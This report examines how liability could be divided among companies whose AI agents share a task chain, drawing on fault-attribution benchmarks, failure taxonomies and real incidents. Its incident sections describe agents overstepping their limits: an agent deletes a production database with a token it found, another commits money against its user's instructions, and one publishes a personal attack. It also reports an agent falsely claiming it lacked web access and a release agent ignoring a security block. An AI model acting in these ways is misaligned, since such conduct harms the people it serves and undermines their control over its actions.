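In 2012, the psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado asked people to judge teams whose members took turns in a challenge. Participants gave the last player less blame or credit when the team's result was already certain before that player's turn, but only if the player knew it was certain.

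C could not expect the same leniency, because the loss was not yet certain when its agent received the wrong account number. People might therefore blame C heavily for a mistake that B could have avoided for a third of the cost.

People may also behave less honestly when they delegate to a machine. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies in *Nature* with more than 8,000 participants. In many of the studies, participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

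A vague goal let participants benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. The language models in these studies were also much more willing than human agents to follow openly dishonest instructions. An operator could similarly benefit from misconduct it never requested if it told its orchestrator to finish tasks as cheaply as possible and didn't ask how. A rule that excused the operator because it hadn't requested the harmful step would reward vague instructions.

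These experiments used small payments and made nobody legally liable, so they are better evidence of how jurors might assign blame, and of what tempts people who delegate, than of how a company with lawyers and a compliance department would respond to a new rule.

### Why agent chains are a harder case

Payment firms are easier to regulate than the operators of AI agents. The firms need permission to do business and belong to shared payment systems, and investigators can usually identify the sender and recipient of a transfer. The UK could therefore bind both the sending and receiving firms to the 50:50 split before any scam took place. A marketplace for agents could also bind its members to a rule in advance, but operators who disliked the rule could offer their agents elsewhere, much as scammers turned to international payments.

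Liability costs can also be a bigger problem for small companies. Refund costs rose by less than 0.5% of revenue at most of the UK firms that provided figures, but at one they rose by 2.6%. An operator that earns a few dollars per task could run out of money after a handful of mistakes if it has to cover half of a $10,000 loss each time.

Companies also respond to some liability rules faster than others. UK firms began to prepare once they knew the final rule, months before they had to pay anything, and claims then reached them within days of a customer's report. Companies learn much more slowly from lawsuits. Currie and MacLeod report that American malpractice claims took an average of six years to settle, and that the fall in accidental deaths was largest more than five years after a reform. An operator may replace the model inside its agent several times before a court decides who was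 at fault for the first version's mistake.

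## Experiments on tracing faults in chains of AI agents

Dividing blame by fault works only if someone can find out whose agent erred, which can take courts years. Computer scientists are trying to do it in minutes by giving a language model the log of a failed task and asking it which agent caused the failure and at which step. A rule that assigns blame by position, such as always blaming the last agent, needs no such investigation. The case for investigating therefore depends on how often the software names the right agent and how often a guess based on position would also be right.

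### What counts as the decisive error

Most of this research uses the definition of a "decisive error" from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). An agent's mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the failed task succeed. Everything before the mistake stays the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If a log contains several decisive errors, the earliest one gets the blame.

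Under this definition, B is at fault in the invoice chain. A correction by A's orchestrator or C's agent would also have saved the payment, but B's mistake came first. The definition is similar to the legal but-for test, with an added rule that the earliest wrongdoer takes all the blame.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blame a later agent if it had the explicit job of catching an error and missed it, because the task could still have been saved. If A had given its orchestrator the job of verifying every account number, Chen and colleagues would blame A, while Zhang and colleagues would blame B.

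Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, re-examined the logs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled. In 58.7% of them, a verifier or an orchestrator did not flag the decisive error and was not blamed for it. In a set of simulated accidents, Du and Chen then varied only the standard of duty that each party had to meet, and the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of them. A court that relied on a fault-tracing tool would adopt its designers' view of who ought to catch mistakes.

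Even with an agreed definition, labelling is slow and uncertain. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling Zhang and colleagues' 184 logs, or 27 minutes a log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before they discussed them. Twenty-seven minutes of expert time costs little compared with a $10,000 payment but far too much for a $10 purchase. Chen and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

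Some failures have no decisive error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of a single customer-service agent against a database to find the action that had made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 cases, or 11%. In the others, the agent had stopped too early, and its last attempt or its handover to a human was labeled the decisive error by convention.

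Researchers can avoid these disputes by planting a fault themselves, so they know where it is. But planted faults may not resemble natural ones, and the files can reveal where they are. *BLADE* (2026), a paper on a recent attribution method, had to remove data that revealed the locations of the planted errors.

### From one step in seven to about half

Zhang and colleagues released their logs as a benchmark, or standard test set, called Who&When, which covers 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of them, each for a single question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and read files.

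The experiments tested three ways of using the language model GPT-4o to find which agent and which step caused a failure. The model read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half that seemed to contain the error. The best average scores were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

No single method was best at identifying both the agent and the step at fault. Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to identify the agent, but it found the right step in under 9% of cases. For the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in finding the step fell to almost zero. Identifying the agent matters more for liability, because an operator pays for its agent's failure whichever step went wrong. A court deciding whether the operator had been careless would still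 want to know the step.

Training a model specifically to trace faults helped. AgenTracer, from late 2025, is a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B trained on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Naagarajan and Streif list its published scores for finding the faulty step. On the automatically assembled systems, it scored 42.9% when given the correct answer to the task and 37.3% without it. On Magentic-One, it scored 20.7%. These figures need some caution because AgenTracer's developers haven't released the trained model, and Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results of AgenTracer or three similar systems.

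Better records also help. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that this made at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with full traces, including every agent's instructions, inputs and tool results. Given the full trace and the correct answer, GPT-4o named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers hid the inputs and the description of the system, the scores fell to 54% and 17%. Correcting a suspected mistake and rerunning the chain from that step raised the score for the step to 33.3%.

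Companies in a shared chain will often have only the poorer records. Because A2A keeps a remote agent's inner workings private, A could investigate its own orchestrator with a full trace but B's agent only from the outside. The gap between 54% and 66% roughly indicates how much a legal duty to disclose full records might improve fault tracing.

The newest models do better still. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several commercial models on Who&When logs without special training. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One failures, and GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the failures from automatically assembled systems. But these percentages are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 63 logs. If Opus 5 was right about 23 of 28, its true accuracy could plausibly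 be between about 64% and 92%.

Zheng and colleagues also found signs that a model's internal activity can contain information about a fault that is missing from its answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, as it processed a log. In failures from automatically assembled systems, the classifiers found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best method of asking the model directly. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from how investigators question the model.

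Faults are hard to trace partly because an early mistake can look harmless even when its consequences look terrible. In one log, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to recover. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, argue that methods which score each step separately tend to identify a failed recovery attempt as the mistake instead of the click. When a step looks strange, their method shifts suspicion to the earlier steps it relied on. Using a model with 9 billion parameters and no access to the correct answers, it found the right step in 47.6% and 34.5% of cases on the two parts of Who&When, and in 35.7% and 23.2% on two parts of TraceElephant.

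If investigators' software tends to attribute failures to late steps, a rule that divides blame by fault will give results closer to those of the last-actor rule. In the invoice chain, C's payment to a stranger looks alarming, while B's report of a completed task looks normal.

### How often a guess from position would be right

Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that assign blame without using the log. Always blaming the last step was right for 12.1% of the Magentic-One failures in Who&When. Always blaming the first step was right for 15.9% of the other failures, and no other simple positional rule did better on those. A rule that blames the last *agent* would be right at least as often as one that blames the last step, because it would also be right when that agent made the decisive error at an earlier step.

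In TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners were at fault in 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system. The agents that carried out tasks, such as searching the web or editing code, were at fault in roughly half or more.

| Who gets the blame | Test cases | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the last step | Who&When, Magentic-One | At least 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Always the first step | Who&When, other systems | At least 15.9% | 15.9% |
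| Always the orchestrator | TraceElephant | 18% to 29% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4o's choice, best methods | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o's choice, full traces | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Opus 5's choice | Who&When, other systems | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Opus 5's choice | Who&When, Magentic-One | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Software that reads the log is now clearly better at naming the agent at fault than a guess based only on position. Its advantage at naming the faulty step is more recent. Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published results on Who&When with the best positional guess, and only six beat it by more than chance could explain. AgenTracer did so on the automatically assembled systems but not on Magentic-One. The best original result on Magentic-One was 8.6%, lower than the 12.1% from always blaming the last step.

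The labelling convention can make a rule of always blaming the last step look much more accurate than it is. On three sets of failures in which the customer-service agent mostly gave up, the rule matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time, because under the convention the last step was labelled as the fault. On failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, the rule did little better than chance.

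How much blame the orchestrator gets also depends on definitions. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a test on difficult science questions in which at least one agent answered correctly 95.5% of the time, but the orchestrated system did so only 87.4% of the time. In at least 64% of its failures, then, the system had a correct answer available and didn't use it. Anyone who thinks the orchestrator's job is to choose among the agents' answers would blame it for most of the failures, while someone looking for the earliest mistake would blame an agent that answered wrongly.

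Some attribution methods use a step's position in the log. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each step's score based on it. This is sensible for debugging if errors cluster in certain places. In a liability case, it would mean that the damages an operator owed depended partly on where other companies' agents had failed.

### Accidents with several culprits or none

In all these benchmarks, the task is to name one culprit. Du and Chen tested how often that makes sense by planting faults in a small chain they had built, in which a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. The aggregator had a declared duty to combine the solvers' answers in a set way. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had done its duty.

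That proportion reflects how Du and Chen assigned duties, so it wouldn't carry over to other chains. Their choice also gives their own system, Audita, an advantage over rivals that don't take duties into account. Another of their results depends less on that choice. When they simulated accidents that nobody had caused and asked language models who was to blame, with "NONE" as a possible answer, the models blamed someone every time.

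The IMDA group considered a similar case, in which nobody had been careless. Under negligence law, the victim should bear that loss. An automated tool for tracing faults that always assigned blame would in effect replace negligence with strict liability for whichever company it identified.

Du and Chen also show that a company can make someone else's agent look responsible. Suppose C programs its agent to send a payment to a stranger only when a message from B is present. The loss would not have happened without B's message, so B counts as a cause under the but-for test even though it did nothing wrong. Under Audita, a party is culpable only if its own signed messages show that it broke a registered duty.

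This protection requires every agent to sign its messages, all communication to go through the recorded channel, and investigators to be able to rerun the components exactly. Most chains today don't meet all these requirements. Commercial models that run on their developers' servers usually don't produce exactly the same output when rerun, so Audita can offer only statistical evidence for them.

### Telling agents that they are responsible

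In the experiments so far, the investigator reads a log, but when several companies share a chain, the investigator may have only the reports that each company's agent filed. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, studied this situation with a simulated supply chain of six agents, which certified raw materials, manufactured a product, inspected it, shipped it, received it at a distribution centre and received it at a shop.

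Arslan planted one defect in each faulty run, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. The defect started equally often at each of the first five links, and never at the last, because no later agent could have noticed it there. Under this design, blaming the last agent would always be wrong, and blaming any other fixed link would be right 20% of the time. Each faulty run had a matching run without the defect, so that Arslan could count false alarms. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini in one version and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other, with 345,600 requests to each model.

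Arslan's main question, registered in advance, was whether the wording of responsibility affected agents' reporting of problems. Some agents read that they were individually responsible for flagging problems, and others read that all the companies shared the responsibility. People are sometimes slower to act when many others could, so Arslan predicted that the shared-responsibility wording would reduce reporting more in chains belonging to three or six companies than in chains belonging to one.

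It didn't. The estimated effect was +1.1 percentage points with one model and −1.3 with the other, and neither differed significantly from zero.

Wording did have some effect on how well agents told faulty runs from clean ones, which Arslan measured as the rate of justified alarms minus the rate of false ones. Individual wording improved this score by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, regardless of the number of companies. But Arslan hadn't planned to test this, and the result for GPT-4.1 mini came almost entirely from the most emphatic of three phrasings, which improved its score by 9.3 points, against 0.8 and 1.4 for the others. When similar wording referred to documentation instead of responsibility, the individual version made both models about 4.6 points worse.

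None of these experiments tests a liability rule. The agents had no money to lose, and Arslan acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether they were motivated or just following instructions. Liability affects the operator, which decides whether to buy a check, how to write the agent's instructions and which model to use. The evidence on how firms respond when they have to pay for losses comes from payment companies and hospitals. Operators could try Arslan's wording as a cheap precaution, but they would need to measure its effect on their particular model, because a phrase that helps one model may do nothing for another.

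### When the auditor repeats the accusations

An agent that raised an alarm also filed a report with its observations and the step it suspected. Arslan gave these reports to an auditor, another language model called Qwen3-30B, and asked it where the fault had entered.

In chains of GPT-4.1 mini agents, the auditor identified the faulty step 26.0% of the time, compared with 63.9% when it read the original documents instead. The agents' suspicions explain much of the difference. In 95% of runs, the auditor chose a step that at least one agent had accused, and those accusations were often wrong. When the defect was a missing record, GPT-4.1 mini accused the first link 95% of the time, wherever the fault was.

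In 59.5% of the runs that Arslan compared, no agent had named the true origin. The auditor, shown the agents' accusations, was right in only 4.1% of these runs, far below the 20% expected from guessing. When it was given the original documents from the same runs without the accusations, it was right in 60.3%.

Arslan then deleted one clause from each report, the one that named the suspected step, and left the observations alone.

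| Agents in the chain | Was the true origin among the agents' suspicions? | Auditor right with the accusation | Auditor right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Removing the accusations therefore makes the auditor much more accurate when the agents are wrong and somewhat less accurate when they are right. On these figures, it improves overall accuracy if the agents miss the true origin in more than about a quarter of cases, for either model. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed it in 27% of cases, very close to that threshold, and removing the accusations left the auditor's overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.5% instead of 63.2%. With GPT-4.1 mini, overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5%.

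Arslan's original study was not planned to test this effect, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but the effect held up in two further tests with plans fixed in advance. When the agents were wrong, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also audited better without the accusations, by 8.5 to 39 points. In a software-delivery chain, the gains were 48 and 61 points, and removing the accusations did not clearly make the auditors worse when the agents were right. Both chains were simulations, so the size of the effect in real disputes is unknown.

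The auditor was also poor at rejecting false alarms. When an agent raised an alarm but nothing was wrong, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It accused nobody in any of the 7,996 clean runs where every agent stayed silent.

This seems to conflict with Du and Chen's finding that language models always blame someone. The results probably differ because of whether the auditor already assumes there is a defect. In Arslan's clean runs, the instructions said that there might be no defect. An earlier version of the instructions wrongly said there was one, and the auditor accepted this in 62% of silent clean runs for one model and 83% for the other. A victim who brings a claim has already lost something, so an investigator in a liability case starts by assuming there was a defect, which produces more false accusations.

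Position mattered too. The next table covers the GPT-4.1 mini runs in which no agent had named the true origin.

| Link where the fault entered | Auditor right with the accusation | Auditor right without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 52.8% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 73.5% |

Without the accusations, the auditor traced late faults much better than early ones. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Magentic-One, where GPT-4o located 8% of the errors that occurred in the first third of the log, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Many of Magentic-One's failures begin early, with the orchestrator's plan. The companies at the start of a chain, including the one that runs the orchestrator, may therefore be the hardest to hold to account if blame depends only on tracing the fault.

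Arslan also checked whether agents protect their own company. Company loyalty explained nothing once Arslan took position in the chain into account. When six companies shared the GPT-4.1 mini chain, agents traced the fault correctly in 6.1% of cases if it began with their own company and 37.2% if it began elsewhere. But an agent's own faults are also the nearest ones, and agents were just as bad at tracing some nearby faults when a single company owned the whole chain.

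### How accurate blame has to be

An agent can still have an incentive to run a check even if investigators fail to blame it for most of the errors it causes. In the invoice chain, B's check costs $20 a task and reduces expected losses by $150. Suppose an investigator blames B for a fraction *h* of the errors it causes, and B pays the full $10,000 each time it is blamed. The check saves B $150 × *h*, so B checks if *h* is more than $20 / $150, or about 13%.

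Every recent method identifies the right agent far more often than that. Even an investigator that picked one of the three companies at random would blame B a third of the time, and checking would save B $50. For a company that cares only about average costs, random blame is the same as equal sharing, so B again stops checking once there are eight companies.

Greater accuracy can also lead to the cheapest outcome, in which only B checks and each task costs $70. If A is already checking, B's check prevents only $37.50 of expected losses, so B adds its own only if *h* is above about 53%. Above that level, B checks regardless of what it expects A to do, and A has no reason to check. GPT-4o's 65.9% accuracy with full traces would be enough if it held for B's errors.

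The 13% threshold applies to each operator's own errors, though, while the benchmarks mostly report one score for all agents together. That score can hide how rarely a particular agent's errors are traced to it. A rule that always blames the orchestrator would name the right agent in perhaps a quarter of failures, which is above 13%, but it would never blame B, even when B was at fault.

Arslan's results show that B's chance of being blamed could fall to 4.1% if no other agent suspects B and the auditor relies on the agents' reports. The check would then be worth only $6.15 to B, so B wouldn't buy it. Removing the accusations raises the check's value to about $68, and using the original documents raises it to about $90. For faults at the second link, the auditor's success rate was only 8.8% even with the accusations removed, which is too low.

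The threshold also rises when B can't pay in full. If B owns only $2,500, it loses a quarter as much when blamed, so a check is worthwhile only if B expects to be blamed for at least about 53% of its errors. An investigator accurate enough to make a large company careful could still leave a small one with no reason to be careful.

Fairness is harder to preserve than incentives. Suppose B checks every invoice and the investigator is right 65.9% of the time. In 1,000 tasks there will be about five wrong payments, and on average 1.7 of those bills, or $17,000, will go to A or C for an error that B's agent made. This doesn't weaken B's reason to check, but A and C would have to charge more or buy insurance, and a single $10,000 bill could ruin a small operator that had done nothing wrong. The gains and losses from misplaced blame might even out for a company that faced many disputes, but not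 for a company that faced only one.

The calculation also assumes that B can't influence its chance of blame. If auditors relied on agents' reports, B could instruct its agent to blame someone else. Arslan's agents didn't shield their own company, but nobody had told them to. At a 60.3% chance of blame, B's best choice is to check, at an expected cost of about $50 a task. If misleading reports cut the chance to 4.1%, B could skip the check and expect to pay $8.20. This would be much harder if the investigator compared the invoice with the number B's agent returned, because B would have to falsify a document that A and the supplier also hold.

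## Failure logs and incident reports from multi-agent systems

When a benchmark's task is to identify which agent made the mistake, the answer has to be an agent, even if the engineer who designed the chain wrote vague instructions or left out a check. Researchers who sort failures by type avoid this restriction, and their records suggest that design and coordination problems cause a large share of failures.

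### What the MAST study recorded

The best-known classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected the full logs, or traces, of seven multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks. Expert annotators read traces without a fixed list of errors and built categories from what they saw. Annotators then labelled the same traces independently and reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A language model applied the finished categories to a larger set of 1,642 traces.

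| Category | Examples | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats finished steps, ignores the task's requirements or doesn't know when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask for missing information, ignores another agent's input or acts against its own reasoning | 32.3% |
| Verification | The system stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all | 23.5% |

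The first two rows add up to 76.5% of failures, but they include two kinds that a single agent working alone could produce. One is repeating a finished step, which counts as a design problem and makes up 15.7% of all failures. The other is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which counts as misalignment between agents and makes up 13.2%. Without those two, the total is 47.6%, so about half is a more defensible estimate of the share of failures that came from design or coordination instead of one agent's mistake.

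Cemri and colleagues also tried changing the design of ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of agents. The original version succeeded on 25% of a set of programming tasks. With the same underlying model, clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%, and a new workflow raised it to 40.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 tasks, in which case the larger gain would be five extra successes.

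In a chain that crosses companies, A would usually make such changes, because A decides how its orchestrator divides the work and when a task counts as finished. This is a reason to assign A some of the blame even when B's agent makes the visible mistake. But each system in the MAST study had a single owner, so the study doesn't cover companies that hide information from each other or want different things.

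### Newer models still don't check each other's claims

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different people or organisations. It covers more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service, software releases and contract negotiations. Each agent had private documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

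No agent in these runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but they accepted statements about documents, stock or access without checking them unless the scenario's designers had built in a check, such as an automatic comparison of two results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in a forecasting pipeline, where later stages gave a confident probability without confirming that earlier stages had found any real evidence.

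The invoice chain would therefore start from its worst case, in which nobody checks and each task costs $200. C's agent could have questioned the account number, but these results suggest that it wouldn't have unless C had paid for a check and made it compulsory. A liability rule has to apply to the people who decide whether to do that. Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged the failures partly with software, and they present their results as evidence of which failures occur, not how often.

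Adding a check may also help less than it appears to. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that agents built on the same model make correlated choices, so a poor decision tends to repeat across many of them. The earlier figures are based on A's check catching three-quarters of the errors that B's check missed. If both companies used the same model and A's check missed exactly the same errors as B's, using both checks would cost $110 a task instead of $72.50.

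Stronger models seem to fail in simpler ways. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applies the MAST categories to 310 traces of agents handling IT problems. Failed runs of Gemini 3 Flash contained an average of 2.6 kinds of failure, compared with 5.3 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Cemri, Pan and Stoica attribute the higher figure to small reasoning errors that tended to set off others. Blame should be easier to assign when there are fewer faults to choose from, although the comparison is between two models, not between older and newer ones.

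Most attribution benchmarks attribute each failure only to the earliest decisive mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds and got it wrong. It allows several labels per failure because causes can interact. A rule that blamed only the agent that made the first mistake would ignore the other causes.

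### Faults outside the agents

Sometimes the fault lies outside the agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) examined 1,196 failures that developers had described on GitHub. It traced 51.7% to the agent and 47.5% to outside conditions, such as a tool that had changed or stopped working. The other 0.8% had mixed causes. Failures of external tools and interfaces were the most common type, at 26.3%, ahead of agents misusing their tools, at 14.9%.

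The 0.8% figure makes shared causes look rarer than they are, because Li and colleagues split each report into separate faults before labelling them. Of the 467 reports that contained a failure, 301 contained more than one. A lawyer might see one of those reports as a single accident with several causes, but Li and colleagues counted several failures with one cause each. The reports also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers probably report a broken connection more readily than a bad plan.

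Labels of this kind are uncertain even when people apply them carefully. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 536 failures, and a fourth reviewed the evidence and chose the final label. All three had chosen that label in 35% of cases, and none had in 19%. Language models overlook failures too. When people audited 45 traces that a model had labelled for *MASIF* (2026), they found 21 more failures in 11 of them. Over half of *MASIF*'s traces come from the MAST collection, so a study from 2026 may still describe the behaviour of much older models.

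### PocketOS: one agent and four companies

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The incident involved a single agent rather than a chain, but that agent depended on products from three other companies. PocketOS used the coding tool Cursor, which ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

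The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't work. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), it then searched PocketOS's code and found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, bubbles.town reports, but it also allowed its holder to delete stored data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

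| Point in the incident | Who could have acted | What would have prevented or reduced the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | PocketOS | Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it, and a recent backup somewhere else |
| Before the task | Railway | Issuing tokens that work only for their stated purpose, and storing backups apart from the data |
| When the login failed | Cursor and Anthropic | Making the agent stop and ask before it used a token it had found |
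| At the deletion | Railway | Asking a person to confirm |

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), the next day. He blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", apparently meaning Cursor and Railway. The confession in the title was a list of safety rules that the agent produced when he asked it to explain itself. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, and it can sound convincing whether or not it is true. A log of the agent's commands would be much better evidence.

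PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, distinguishes an agent's instructions from its access. The agent broke its instructions but stayed within the access the token gave it. Instructions alone protect a company only if the agent follows them every time, whereas a token limited to web domains would have made this deletion impossible.

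PocketOS and its customers suffered most of the harm. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that the company had to use a three-month-old backup, so rental firms worked through a weekend without recent reservations and customer records. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Crane's post drew 4.5 million views, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, joined the public discussion. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that he helped restore data within an hour of joining. Railway also changed its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

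Railway made that change without a court finding it liable. Bad publicity can evidently prompt some of the care that a liability rule is meant to encourage, as the study of doctors also suggested. But it worked here because the founder had a dramatic story and a large audience. A customer who loses $10,000 because of a misread digit is unlikely to get as much attention as the founder's 4.5 million views.

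### The agent that agreed to a sponsorship

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent ran on Tasklet, which is made by Shortwave. Overnight, it looked for people connected with the event, messaged them and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), which reprints a *New York Times* report, gives this account.

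Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. His actual loss may be smaller, since he might have had to pay something anyway.

This case also involved only one agent, although it dealt with people outside the company that made it. Heyneman could have set a spending limit or required his approval before the agent sent anything. Shortwave could have made approval the default for any message that promised money. The businessman could have asked for a signature before treating the deal as final. Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, later recommended letting the agent draft any number of emails but having a person check each one before it goes out.

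Yao would make Shortwave's liability depend on whether its product let an agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts. This division is sensible, but it leaves open which of them is the operator, since Heyneman gave the agent its task and Shortwave supplied the service it ran on. A positional rule that blames "the operator" couldn't settle the case without a definition of that term.

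In February 2026, a software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. According to Yao, the person running the agent had given it wide freedom to contribute code and write a blog, and reportedly didn't review the post. The maintainer had no chance to prevent the attack, but the person running the agent could have reviewed its posts, and the developers of the agent's software could have required approval before publication.

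### Failures that passed between agents

Detailed records of real failures that passed from one company's agent to another's are harder to find. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports that in a 2026 cybersecurity incident, OpenAI agents made contact through a shared store of software packages, and most of those active there joined an attack. The clearest step-by-step examples come from simulations by Shekkizhar and colleagues, in which nobody lost money but the researchers had every agent's log.

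In one group of scenarios, only one agent on the team could reach the web. Its usual browsing tool was switched off, but it could still have fetched pages by writing and running a short program. It told the others it had no access. They believed it, nobody suggested another attempt, and the team failed. The agent with web access could have tried writing the program. The lead agent, which files the final answer, could have asked what it had tried, and the designers could have given the team an accurate list of each agent's abilities.

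A software release failed in almost the opposite way. A security review agent marked a package as malicious with the flag "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped the code anyway. The reviewer did its job. The release agent had a clear warning, though the designers of the process could also have prevented the failure by making the flag stop the release automatically. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend building such safeguards into the messages that agents exchange instead of relying on better prompts.

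A loss like Heyneman's could also happen in a chain of agents. In the simulations, agents that passed on part of a task often dropped or changed limits such as a maximum price or a requirement for approval. If an orchestrator left out the spending cap when it handed the negotiation to another company's agent, that agent might agree to a sponsorship without breaking any instruction it had received.

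The table applies the three rules to these cases as if each had caused a loss that an outsider wanted to recover.

| Case | Last-actor rule | Orchestrator rule | Sharing rule | Others who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | PocketOS | PocketOS | PocketOS alone | Railway, Cursor and Anthropic |
| Davos sponsorship | Heyneman or Shortwave, whichever counts as the operator | The same | The same | The other of the two |
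| Published attack | Whoever ran the agent | The same | The same | The developers of its software |
| Wrong report of no web access | The lead agent's operator | The lead agent's operator | Both operators, or mainly the web agent's if fault decides | The designers of the team |
| Ignored security warning | The release agent's operator | The lead agent's operator | All the operators, or mainly the release agent's if fault decides | The designers of the release process |

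When only one agent acts, all three rules make its operator bear the loss. None of the rules covers suppliers. In the PocketOS case, Railway could have taken some of the simplest precautions, but it ran no agent, so a rule that divides losses only among agents' operators would not apply to it. PocketOS would have to bring a separate claim against Railway, subject to any limits in their contract. Nearly half the failures in Li and colleagues' GitHub records came from outside the agent, so this gap could matter often.

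The last two cases show when the last-actor rule makes sense. The release agent had a specific warning and needed only to obey it, while the lead agent in the web example had false information and no sign that anything was wrong. One way to distinguish these cases is to hold the last operator liable only if the record shows that its agent had a warning. This rule would resemble the old doctrine of last clear chance, and under it C would not be liable for the misread digit.

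### When the nearest human takes the blame

The rules so far assign losses to companies, but companies can pass the blame to their own staff or customers. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

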